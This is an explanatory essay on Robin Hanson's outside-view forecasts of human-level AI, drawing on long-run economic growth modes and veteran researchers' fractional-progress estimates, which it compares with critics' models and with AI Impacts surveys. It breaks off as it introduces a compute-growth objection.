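# Robin Hanson's outside-view arguments on AI timelines: economic growth modes and researchers' estimates of progress

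## The outside view and Hanson's two questions

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has forecast human-level AI, meaning AI that can do roughly everything people can do, using evidence that does not depend on how such a machine would work. He looked at the long history of world economic growth and expected that the economy could jump to a far faster pace within about a century, perhaps because of AI. He also took veteran AI researchers' estimates of how far their subfields had come, assumed progress would continue at the same rate, and concluded that human-level AI was at least a century away and perhaps many centuries. Both forecasts use what psychologists call the outside view.

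### A textbook that took eight years

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who named the outside view with Amos Tversky, came upon it in the 1970s, after he assembled a team to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. As Kahneman recalls in *Beware the 'inside view'*, the team had been meeting every Friday for about a year when he asked each member to write down how long a finished draft would take. The answers clustered around two years, and none exceeded two and a half. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, about other groups that had started from scratch and reached the same stage. Fox, whose own guess had matched the others', said that about 40 percent of those groups had never finished and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team carried on, and the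 book took another eight years.

The members' written guesses were an inside view, a forecast based on a model of the case's own causes and details, such as the outline and the time the first chapters had taken. Fox's second answer was an outside view, a forecast based on the record of similar past cases, which are called the reference class. The forecaster takes a baseline prediction from that record and adjusts it for whatever else they know, as Fox did when he ranked the team. The inside view went wrong because nobody could foresee the particular divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic problems that would slow the work. Each was improbable, but some such trouble was likely, and the other teams' records already included it.

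Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke and claims only that a properly chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies. In a 1993 paper that Hanson quotes at length in his blog post *Beware the Inside View*, Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued that the outside view is much more likely to be realistic than the inside view when people apply both with equal skill. They also conceded that the outside view is conservative and "will fail to predict extreme and exceptional events". This concession is awkward for anyone forecasting human-level AI, whose arrival would presumably be such an event.

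In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) suggested to a mailing list of futurists that people may overestimate technical change because they imagine the process that leads to an innovation instead of "looking at how long similar innovations have taken in the past".

The prediction then depends heavily on which events count as similar. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who once shared a blog with Hanson, complained of "reference class tennis" in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. One blogger had classed belief in a "Singularity", an overwhelming change that smarter machines might bring, with other beliefs in the coming of a new world, and gave that class a success rate of zero. Hanson classed the same event with past jumps to faster growth, counted perhaps four of them, and reached a very different prediction. The outside view has no rule for choosing between the two classes.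 A commenter on the same essay argued that an outside view deliberately ignores some of the evidence, and that the only reason to do so is to compensate for flaws in human judgment. Anyone who rejects an inside view would therefore first have to argue that bias has distorted it.

### The trouble with asking experts for a date

Part of that argument is easy to supply for dates of human-level AI, because researchers' estimates depend heavily on how the question is framed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In aggregate, respondents gave a 50 percent chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When asked when machines could do the same for every occupation, they put the 50 percent date at 2116. An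 occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are almost seventy years apart.

Wording may not explain the whole gap. Grace and colleagues point out that only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, and that the question about all occupations followed several about particular jobs. They also randomly assigned respondents to two question formats, which allows a cleaner comparison. On the task question, the even-odds date was 17 years away for respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years, and 34 years away for those who were given years and asked for probabilities. These dates are now three years old, but a change of format that doubles the answer is a reason to distrust any date obtained this way. Grace and colleagues also note that their respondents, though experts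 in AI, may lack skill in forecasting.

Individual predictions are no more reliable. Armstrong and Sotala's review of AI predictions cites one from 2011 that AI would be replacing scientists within a decade. This had not happened by 2021.

Hanson has a psychological explanation. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview with the forecasting research group AI Impacts, he called an earlier version of the gap between tasks and jobs "kind of bothersome" and traced it to the difference between thinking about things in the abstract and thinking about them close up. People feel sure that they will have a happy marriage, he said, but much less sure that a particular relationship will get through next week. A question about AI in general invites abstract thinking, in which people trust simple theories and neglect messy details. A researcher who has spent twenty years on one set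 of problems will remember the remaining obstacles when asked how much progress there has been.

Hanson says experience also helps researchers recognize when a problem has been simplified. In the 1960s, people thought a machine able to play chess could do anything. Decades later, when AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, impressed the public, a veteran could list the assumptions that had made the problem easier.

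This plausibly explains why the answers disagree, but it does less to show which of them is right. Unstable guesses could be too early or too late. Hanson's argument also requires close-up judgments to be more accurate, and the inconsistency in the surveys does not by itself show that they are.

### One question about the economy, one about research

Before becoming an economist, Hanson worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, first at Lockheed's AI center and then in the AI group at NASA Ames. He worked on probability, which was then marginal in the field. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he recalls that when he presented a paper at the main international AI conference in 1991, a questioner asked how the work could be AI, "since it uses math". He received a doctorate in social science from Caltech in 1997 and joined the economics faculty at George Mason University in 1999, according to his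 faculty page, *Robin D Hanson*. Outside the debate about AI, he is best known for his work on prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts.

Hanson's first question was when economic growth might next change its pace, and by how much. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) describes the past as a few long growth modes, periods in which one process makes the economy grow at a steady exponential rate, and considers whether another, faster mode might follow. His second question was for AI researchers with about twenty years in a subfield. He asked them what share of the distance to human-level ability the subfield had covered in that time, and whether progress had sped up. An answer to the first part is called a fractional-progress estimate.

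The two questions measure different things. The growth question is about world product, the total value of what the world economy produces in a year. Hanson fits curves to those totals, and the fit would be the same whether steam engines or better seed caused a given rise. He discusses possible causes of a future jump, including computers that replace most human labor, but his forecast does not use them. The polling question is only about research in fields such as robotics or language processing. The answers are percentages of the way to human ability, and they do not imply anything about how fast the economy will grow.

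So economic growth could be fast while AI progress is slow, or the reverse. Another invention could speed up the economy while AI research advanced slowly; Hanson mentions mature nanotechnology as one that people have proposed. Or AI could match people in many subfields while something else, such as an energy shortage, kept the economy growing at its old pace.

### Doubling times and trends

Hanson states growth rates as doubling times. The doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate, and for a quantity that grows by a fraction *g* each year it is

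*T* = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*).

If output grows 4.7 percent a year, *g* is 0.047, and *T* is 0.693 divided by 0.0459, or about 15 years. Hanson gave this doubling time for the world economy when he first presented the argument. At this pace, output doubles between six and seven times in a century and grows about a hundredfold. With a doubling time of one month, output would grow about 4,000-fold in a single year.

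Extrapolating a trend means assuming that whatever produced it will keep working in the same way. The polling argument uses the simplest version, a constant speed. If a subfield has covered 10 percent of the distance in 20 years, the whole distance will take 200 years, so 180 remain. The result is very sensitive to the percentage. If the true share were 30 percent, only about 47 years would remain, compared with 380 if it were 5 percent.

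The calculation also assumes that the speed of progress stays constant. Hanson accepted this in the 2019 interview, saying that past experience is a guide only as long as the problems, tools, people and incentives stay broadly alike. Kahneman's example shows a further weakness. Fox could look back on projects that had ended, but a researcher whose subfield is still well short of human ability has no finished case to consult and must judge how much is left, so the percentage still depends a good deal on the inside view.

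In his growth argument, Hanson extrapolates the pattern of earlier jumps in the growth rate. He assumes that the amount of growth between jumps and the increase in speed at each will resemble past values. Extrapolating the current trend instead would give an economy that doubles every 15 years indefinitely. Using earlier jumps is one way to address the concession that outside views miss exceptional events, because the reference class consists of exceptional events, but that class is very small. Hanson acknowledges that he also has to assume a faster mode is possible.

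### From 1998 to 2017

The growth argument came first. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), a short online message from June 1998, suggested that if history was a guide, the economy might move to a faster mode within the next 50 years or so, with a doubling time between one month and four years. Hanson wrote the first version of the paper that September and revised it in the spring of 2000, when he remarked in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (Hanson 2000) that he was now basically predicting a "singularity" in the next century. In the May 2000 text, the window had lengthened to a century and the new doubling time had fallen to weeks. A substantially newer version followed in October.

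Hanson began his polling in 2012, when he returned to a conference on probability in AI and asked a few others who had been in the field for twenty years. He kept collecting answers at workshops and private meetings until September 2017. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists them in a table that the group kept up to date. In June 2016, Oxford University Press published his book *The Age of Em*, about a world of brain emulations, or ems, which are computer models of particular human brains that are detailed enough to behave as those people would.

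In the growth paper, Hanson expects a very dramatic change "within the next century". From the researchers' answers, he infers that human-level AI is probably at least a hundred years away, and "maybe a great many centuries", if the field keeps its present speed. Both could be true, since the growth forecast names no technology. But when he restated the growth argument for general readers in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he wrote that machine intelligence at or above the human level "would do nicely" as a development that might set off the next jump. This makes the two conclusions harder to reconcile, because his colleagues' estimates seemed to place that invention centuries away.

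## Economic history as evidence: growth as a sequence of exponential modes

Hanson fitted his growth modes to 54 estimates of world product, dating from about two million BC to 2000. Economic historians have direct estimates for only the last century or two, so for earlier dates Hanson relied on Brad De Long, who combined estimates of population with estimates of income per head. In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (1998, reposted in 2014), De Long calls the income figures "largely-Malthusian". He assumes that extra output mostly went to feed more people, which kept income near subsistence and made population a fair stand-in for output.

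Hanson kept De Long's series back to 10,000 BC. For earlier dates, De Long had used speculations from a single forty-year-old source. Hanson replaced them with two newer estimates of about ten thousand people around two million BC and half a million around 750,000 BC. Much of his result for the period before farming depends on these two estimates. They imply a fifty-fold rise in 1.25 million years, or one doubling about every 220,000 years, which is almost exactly the pace his model gives for that whole period.

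### Two ways of joining the modes

A sum of four exponential curves, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years, fits the series with an average error of 1.8 percent. The first two curves are easy to identify with hunting and farming, and the last with industry. The 58-year curve is the largest from 1730 to 1903 but has no clear counterpart. Hanson suspected that it appeared only because a plain sum moves from one curve to the next too abruptly to fit the gradual industrial revolution.

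He therefore tried a CES combination (constant elasticity of substitution), a formula that joins two growth modes, with one parameter setting how sharp the change between them is. For modes *x* and *y* it is

*C* = (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*).

Three modes joined in this way fit with an average error of 1.7 percent, using as many free parameters as the sum of four modes. The best simple hyperbola had an average error of 10 percent. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with size, so the fitted curve reaches infinity at a finite date, which was 2004 for Hanson's hyperbola.

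Hanson prefers the CES version. The table gives its three modes, preceded by the growth of animal brains. He includes brain growth because an economy of human-like creatures could not begin until brains reached human size, though he concedes that brain size is not a measure of world product.

| Mode | Doubling time | Largest from | Speed-up over previous mode | Doublings | *a*, joining it to previous mode |
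|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | 16 (of brain size) | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 155 times | 8.9 | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 245 times | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 145 times | more than 9.2 so far | 0.094 |

Taking logarithms of the CES formula and differentiating shows what *a* does. If *x* grows at the rate *g*ₓ and *y* at the rate *g*ᵧ, the whole economy grows at

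*g* = (*x*^*a* *g*ₓ + *y*^*a* *g*ᵧ) / (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*).

This is the average of the two rates, weighted by *x*^*a* and *y*^*a*. When *a* is 1, each mode counts in proportion to its output. When *a* is large, nearly all the weight goes to the bigger mode, and growth switches from one rate to the other almost at once. As *a* approaches zero the weights become equal whatever the sizes, and growth stays midway between the two rates. (Hanson's text gives the product *xy* for this case, which would add the rates instead of averaging them.)

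Farming and hunting competed for the same land and labor, and Hanson takes the high value of *a* for that transition, 2.4, to mean that farming replaced hunting. Farming's weight rises from 10 to 90 percent in about 2,400 years, less than three of its doubling times. Industry and farming helped each other, since better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology improved farming. For this transition *a* is 0.094, and industry's weight takes about 430 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent, nearly seventy of its doubling times.

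This slow change explains how an economy that doubles every 15 years can contain a mode that doubles every 6.3. Farming grows at ln 2/909, or 0.08 percent a year, and industry at ln 2/6.3, or 11 percent. The two modes are equal in size in 2020, so in 2000 industry was e^(−0.109 × 20), or 0.11, times the size of farming. Raising this ratio to the power 0.094 gives 0.81, so industry's weight is 0.81/1.81, or 0.45. With that weight, the economy should have been growing at about 5 percent a year in 2000 and doubling in about 14 years, close to the pace Hanson observed.

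Growth between 2000, when Hanson wrote, and 2019 did not speed up as the CES version of his model implies. By the same arithmetic, industry's rising weight should have made output grow about 2.7-fold over that period. It only doubled, according to David Roodman, who studied long-run growth for the foundation Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving (*Modeling the Human Trajectory*, 2020).

Hanson also explains why an economy might grow in modes. Most fast-growing activities slow down once the size of the surrounding economy limits them. Very rarely, he suggests, one changes the economy so much that everything else speeds up to its pace. Such an activity would exist on a small scale long before it affected economic totals. Organized science is one candidate. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product took about a century to double. A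 faster mode might have to wait until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology.

### How fast and how soon

Hanson forecasts the next transition by treating it as another draw from the distribution that produced the earlier ones. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years, or 329 weeks, by the past speed-ups of 245, 155 and 145 gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks for the next growth mode. He calls this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

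The precision depends on the formula. In the sum of four exponentials, the industrial revolution consists of two smaller jumps, and the same procedure gives doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. This sum and the CES version fit the past about equally well, but the longest of these doubling times is about 160 times the shortest from the CES version.

The date also depends on what is assumed to repeat from one mode to the next. Hanson first assumes that each mode raises world product by a similar factor, compared with what the earlier modes would have produced alone. He then tries assuming instead that each mode goes through a similar number of its own doublings while it is the largest.

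| Version | What repeats | Past mode used | Date of next mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of four | Rise in world product | The three before industry | 1963, 2032, 2066 |
| Sum of four | Rise in world product | Brain growth | 2162 |
| CES | Rise in world product | Farming, hunting | 1976, 1996 |
| CES | Rise in world product | Brain growth | 2072 |
| CES | Mode's own doublings | Farming, hunting | 2067, 2075 |
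| CES | Mode's own doublings | Brain growth | 2120 |

Under the first assumption, two dates predicted by the CES version had already passed without the predicted change when Hanson wrote. The second assumption moves them into the future because it starts counting only in 2020. Farming lasted about 7.6 doublings, and the same number of doublings at 6.3 years each would take about 48 years.

The next growth mode might arrive with little warning. Hanson worked through a transition to an economy that doubles every 2.3 weeks, assuming it would be as gradual, relative to its speed, as the change to industry. If the growth rate rose by a noticeable 6 percent of its previous level in 2041, it would have risen by less than 0.4 percent in 2040. By 2047, the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before.

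These figures come from the May 2000 version, in which Hanson concluded that the economy "will likely see" a very dramatic change within a century. A later version, quoted by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy in *A note on historical economic growth*, changes this to "could see". The abstract of Hanson's December 2000 paper still gives a doubling time measured in days, but says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" that such a mode might appear. Four years later, in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, he again described the past transitions as consistent enough for "a remarkably precise prediction". In the passage quoted by Econlib (2004), he expected a new mode within about seventy years, with wealth doubling every seven to sixteen days.

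Hanson tested the method by refitting both versions to the data up to 1900 and comparing their predictions for the twentieth century with the actual 37-fold growth. The sum of four exponentials predicted 35-fold growth, and the CES version only 22-fold, mainly because it put the date when industry overtakes farming at 2060 instead of 2020. Its doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, was almost unchanged. Hanson concluded that the method is less reliable about timing than about speed. Another forty-year error would move the forecast range from 2067–2120 to 2107–2160.

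This test is easier than the real task, since industrial growth was well under way by 1900. A closer equivalent is to test whether the procedure, applied to the farming mode, predicts industry. Dividing farming's doubling time of 909 years by each of the two earlier speed-ups gives a new doubling time of 3.7 to 5.9 years, not far from industry's 6.3. But if farming had lasted as many doublings as hunting did, industry would have overtaken it around the year 3200, and if it had lasted as many as brain growth, around 9700. Both dates are at least twelve centuries too late. Even this check slightly favors the method, because the 909-year figure comes from a fit that includes the industrial era.

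### Few transitions and guessed populations

World product has gone through only two transitions in this model, and Hanson gets a third speed-up by including the growth of brains. Three similar ratios could easily be a coincidence. Hanson makes his forecast conditional, and he replies that similar forecasts before the earlier transitions would have seemed just as fantastic. That is a fair answer to someone who finds two-week doublings absurd, but it does not make the sample larger. Karnofsky sees no very strong reason to expect successive modes to follow a pattern, and accepts Hanson's extrapolation as "a best guess" about what happens if they do.

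The data are a more serious problem. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel traced the economist Michael Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. De Long took his population figures from Kremer, so Hanson's farming mode rests partly on the same paragraph. De Long argues that using another authority would have made no difference, because nearly all the long-run estimates are close together. But the exception he mentions, an estimate for around 5000 BC, differs from the others by a factor of about eight and falls very near the date at which Hanson's farming mode takes over. The agreement among the other estimates is also weak evidence of their accuracy if the authorities copied one another.

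The oldest figures have a separate weakness because they draw on genetic evidence. A commenter on Garfinkel's post warned that genetic studies estimate "effective" population size, which can fall sharply while the number of living people rises, for example when one tribe replaces another.

Hanson has looked for support outside the series. In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he said that his model predicts a smooth acceleration from about 100,000 years ago to nearly full farming speed about 5,000 years ago, with no revolution in human behavior 50,000 years ago. He cited archaeologists' discoveries of stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than expected and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan full of artifacts typical of much later sites. These finds suggest gradual change, but the model he fitted in May 2000 has a sharp transition to farming. With *a* at 2.4, growth does not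 reach twice its hunting rate until about 7900 BC. If the archaeologists are right, their finds support Hanson's general picture but conflict with his fitted curve.

### Steady acceleration as a rival

Another model of the same history has no separate modes. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), Roodman treats world product since 10,000 BC as a single process in which the growth rate depends on the size of the economy:

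growth rate of *y* = *s y*^*B*.

Growth is exponential if *B* is zero and hyperbolic if *B* is above zero. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or 1.46, so the next doubling takes only 68 percent as long. These shrinking intervals add up to a little more than three times the first doubling time, so output doubles infinitely often in a finite period. In *Historical economic growth trends*, AI Impacts obtained similar values, roughly 0.5 to 0.75, from De Long's data.

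The economic reasoning is that a larger economy produces more ideas, which any number of people can use at once. Roodman adds random shocks to the equation, so that takeoff could have come thousands of years earlier or later. Starting from output in 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047. He reads this as a sign that the economy is unstable and could surge or collapse, not as a forecast of infinite output. An earlier projection gives reason for caution. In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population that reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

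Roodman's own checks give Hanson some support. When he fitted the model only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths, and similar tests put 1870 and 1913 above the 90th. Three surprises in a row suggest that the nineteenth century broke with the earlier pattern. But growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicts, and Hanson's CES version has the same problem.

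Garfinkel doubts that growth accelerated steadily before the industrial revolution. When he estimated how population growth depended on population size up to 1700, his range for the exponent was about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, though he gives the result little weight because the data are poor. He leans toward a "phase transition", a relatively brief change from slow to fast growth. As far as he can tell, most prominent economic historians see the industrial revolution this way. The industrial revolution was also very local. If larger populations invent more, it is odd that Britain produced so many of the key innovations while China, with something like thirty times as many people, made little technical progress.

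The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied under the post that a series of exponentials has more parameters than steady acceleration, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. He also argued that growth must have sped up within the farming era if the usual population figures are right. If population grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700, the same growth rate would imply a 13,000-fold increase over the previous ten thousand years, which is far too much. But he accepted that the estimate for the year 0, on which much of this dispute depends, might be wrong by a factor of two or more. If population only doubled between then and 1500, the implied increase over the earlier period is a hundredfold, which is much more plausible, and the evidence for acceleration within the farming era largely disappears.

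In the same discussion, Roodman objected that hardly anyone who compares these curves states a model of the errors. If the gap between curve and data may take any form, every curve fits. The usual requirement is that errors be independent of one another, because a wrong curve tends to miss in the same direction for long stretches. Hanson himself said the main errors in his fit look like fluctuations lasting 500 to 1,500 years, which suggests they are not independent. This makes it hard to attach any significance to the CES version's slightly smaller error. The comparison with the hyperbola is also unequal, since the hyperbola has far fewer parameters. Garfinkel conceded that he had never said what would count as confirmation, and Roodman admitted that with data this bad, elaborate mathematics might not give more insight than verbal argument.

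Roodman also finds the sum of exponentials hard to believe as a theory. Taken literally, it means that the seeds of every economic revolution existed two million years ago and took different lengths of time to become visible. Hanson's suggestion that each mode needs an economy of a certain size would avoid this problem, but he did not include it in the equations he fitted. Garfinkel notes that economists do have formal models in which an industrial sector overtakes an agricultural one and growth speeds up, so the missing theory could probably be supplied.

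### What the argument supports without the exact curve

The choice between the two models matters less for the coming century than for the past. Garfinkel says that if growth has jumped twice, the natural outside view is to ask how likely it is to jump at least once more. He thinks the probability should be above 50 percent, depending on the starting assumptions, but this estimate doesn't specify when the jump would happen. A participant in a LessWrong discussion, *Phase transitions and AGI*, thought the historical record gives only a relatively weak reason to expect transformative growth within a hundred years.

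Karnofsky thinks the historical record fits steady acceleration reasonably well, but ambiguously. If better data ruled out steady acceleration, he would fall back on Hanson's modes, which also point to a dramatic speed-up this century, and his case would be somewhat weaker. He uses the history mainly to answer people who say that a growth explosion would break a pattern of constant growth and therefore requires exceptional proof. Either model is enough for that, because constant growth is recent in both.

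Tom Davidson's report for the same foundation, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, accepts that growth has accelerated over the long run but does not divide history into modes. Davidson defines explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year. At 30 percent, output doubles in about 2.6 years, which is far slower than Hanson's two weeks. The report also explains the slowdown that is a problem for the other two accounts. For most of history, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Around 1880 people began to have fewer children as they grew richer. Davidson argues that this broke the loop, which would explain why growth has been roughly constant since about 1900. On this account, growth will accelerate again only if something turns extra output into extra ideas, as population growth once did, and Davidson argues that sufficiently advanced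 AI could do so.

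## Survey evidence: how far researchers said their subfields had come

In Davidson's explanation, the next acceleration depends on when AI becomes good enough to produce ideas. The growth record cannot show when that will happen. Hanson's poll of veteran AI researchers is at least directly about how far the field has to go.

### About fifteen conversations

Hanson first made his own estimate, at the 2012 conference where the polling started. He guessed that twenty years of work on probability in AI had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human-level ability, without noticeable acceleration. Over thirty years, he thought progress had even slowed, because Judea Pearl's classic 1988 book had been such a big advance. The demonstration that most impressed him at the conference was a program that wrote sentences about short videos. Human judges rated 27 percent of its descriptions as true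 and 8 percent as describing an important event in the video, which Hanson thought was good for such a hard problem.

The few other veterans he asked there roughly agreed with his figures. He asked later respondents the same question in conversation, sometimes just after they had given a talk. In 2013 he clarified that he meant each field as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier, to avoid the bias of defining a field in hindsight by whatever had succeeded.

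The table lists the answers by the year in which Hanson published them. The last column assumes that progress continues at the same speed.

| Year | Respondent | Subfield | Covered in 20 years | Change of speed | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Hanson and a few others | Probability in AI | 5–10% | None noticeable | 180–380 |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None noticeable | 380 |
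| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None noticeable | 180 |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | – | Over 1,980 |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Language processing | 20% | – | 80 |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | – | – |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early human vision | 5% | Slower | 380 |
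| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower | 180 |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | – | 380 |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in last 2–3 years | 380 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | At human level 20 years ago, now past it | – | – |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in last 5 years | 180 |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in last 5 years | 380 |
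| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Human-understandable explanation | Under 0.5% | – | Over 3,980 |

Peter Norvig, co-author of a widely used AI textbook, is not included because he gave no percentage. He told Hanson in 2014 that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years, but that AI still had far to go on deeper question answering.

Some of these researchers disagreed widely about nearly the same field. Faltings thought that twenty years earlier, computers had already surpassed people at constraint satisfaction (finding values that meet a set of conditions at once). Kautz thought they had only matched people then and had surpassed them since. Rossi, an expert in constraint reasoning, thought her field had covered a tenth of the distance and was slowing down. Legault's figure for robotics is at least five times Dollar's, though Dollar was speaking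 only about grasping. Meese studies human vision, so his answer may be about progress in understanding it rather than progress in AI.

Of the nine researchers who commented on whether progress had changed speed, four reported acceleration, three saw no change and two thought progress had slowed. An older summary by AI Impacts lists only one report of acceleration, which was correct when AI Impacts first published the page in December 2014, before Kelley, Kautz and Legault had answered. These three were the last to comment on speed, and all placed the acceleration within the previous five years. Nobody had reported acceleration in 2012.

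### From a percentage to a date

If a subfield has covered a share *f* of the distance in twenty years and keeps the same speed, the whole distance takes 20/*f* years, and

years left = 20/*f* − 20.

*Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI), from AI Impacts, gives a median of 372 years from 2020 for Hanson's sample. This figure comes from a 5 percent answer given in 2012, with the eight years to 2020 subtracted. Counting the two answers on constraint satisfaction as zero years or leaving them out makes almost no difference, because five people said exactly 5 percent.

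Reading this figure as a date for human-level AI requires several assumptions, the most important being that progress continues at a constant speed. If progress instead sped up smoothly, so that each twenty-year period covered twice as much ground as the one before, a subfield that had just covered its first 5 percent would need about 68 more years instead of 380. Its second decade would have brought only 1.4 times as much progress as its first, and a researcher answering in conversation might not call that acceleration. Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, raised a similar possibility in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* (2015), suggesting that respondents might expect steady exponential growth and not think of it as acceleration.

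The percentages also need a common scale, but research progress has no standard unit. They work best if human-level ability consists of many advances of similar difficulty, because researchers could then roughly count how many their field had made. If success depends instead on a few deep discoveries, a field might look 5 percent complete shortly before it succeeds. The disagreement about constraint problems suggests that Hanson's respondents did not share a scale.

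Finally, AI Impacts assumes that human-level AI will arrive when the median subfield reaches human level. It could arrive sooner if a few fast-moving subfields are enough, or later if it needs a subfield that does not exist yet. Hanson expected it to come later because he thought a broadly capable AI would need most of the subfields, and in *The Age of Em* he estimated that half of them would take two to four centuries. The choice of threshold matters because the estimates vary widely. At a constant rate of progress, language processing would reach human level in 80 years on Cardie's estimate, while Husfeldt's field would need almost four thousand.

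### The same question in a larger survey

AI Impacts and several academic collaborators asked a larger group Hanson's question in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015 responded, or 21 percent of those contacted. Only some of them received the question about progress.

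The question wording appears in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). Respondents named the area they had worked in longest and said how many years they had worked in it. They then estimated what fraction of the distance from the area's state when they started to "roughly human level abilities at the tasks studied in this area" had been covered. They also said whether progress had been faster in the first or second half of their time in the area.

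Because respondents had spent different lengths of time in their areas, AI Impacts replaced the 20 in Hanson's formula with each person's number of years. It then subtracted four years to count from 2020. It used 107 of the 111 responses, leaving out those that put an area at or past human level.

| Respondents | Number | Median years left from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's sample | About 15 | 372 |
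| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in area | 8 | 142 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years | 69 | 24 |

Hanson asked AI Impacts for the comparison by experience in a February 2020 email. Counting only respondents with at least twenty years' experience, the minimum Hanson used, raises the 2016 median fourfold. But only eight people qualify, and Hanson's figure is still more than two and a half times their median.

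The choice of fields may explain part of the remaining difference. Hanson had asked about analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, which nobody in the 2016 survey named. Machine learning researchers are the better sample if their methods can take over the work of those fields, but a poor one if each field has to advance separately. Hanson's method may also have mattered. Grace noted that he polled people in conversation and that their answers agreed with his own, so he may somehow have led them to be modest or to agree with him.

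The 2016 results count against another of her explanations, that asking for a date invites an inside view, which tends to be too optimistic, while asking about past progress invites an outside view. In the full 2016 sample, the two questions gave the same median. When AI Impacts asked for the year in which machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task, the median answer was 40 years from 2016, or 36 years from 2020, which matches the extrapolation exactly. Other ways of asking for a date agreed less well with the extrapolation.

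One smaller result does fit Hanson's view that abstract questions produce optimistic answers. The median time left was 44 years among respondents who named a narrow area, such as robotics, and 32 years among those who named machine learning as a whole. This is odd if human-level machine learning implies human-level performance in each of its parts.

When Grace and colleagues repeated the question in 2023, the median extrapolation had fallen to 19 years, compared with 24 for a direct question about all tasks.

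### Experience or recent acceleration

Veterans' answers imply later dates, which Hanson attributes to their remembering the obstacles. The alternative explanation is that progress has sped up, in which case a researcher who joined in 2011 would have seen only the fast years, while a veteran's average would include the slow ones. In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues found that 67 percent of respondents thought progress had been faster in the second half of their careers, and 10 percent thought it had been faster in the first half. But the median career was only six years long, so most of these comparisons cover a short period.

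If the acceleration continues, the newcomers' estimates should be more accurate, though even those may be too late. AI Impacts points out that the longer averages are the better guide if the recent years were a temporary burst.

The medians can be converted back into rough survey answers. For a researcher with twenty years in an area, 142 years left in 2020 corresponds to an answer of about 12 percent. For one with five years, 24 years left corresponds to about 15 percent. So newcomers seem to have reported at least as much progress in five years as veterans did in twenty. Acceleration alone can explain this only if nearly all the progress of those twenty years came in the last five. That is conceivable for a period that ended in 2016, when neural networks had just taken over much of the field, and it is close to what Kelley and Legault told Hanson. But people may also tend to answer around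 10 or 15 percent whatever the period, in which case the extrapolated date would mostly reflect how long the respondent had been in the field. Eight veterans are too few to tell which explanation is right.

Grace and colleagues asked researchers directly when they expected machines to outperform people at every task, and found that the answers did not vary detectably with the number of years since respondents had started their doctorates. This is surprising if veterans have a better sense of how much work remains. Hanson could reply that a question about AI as a whole lets even veterans think abstractly.

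### A thousandfold more compute every twenty years

Mark Xu, writing up interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, objected instead that Hanson's extrapolation ignores how quickly the resources behind AI research were growing.

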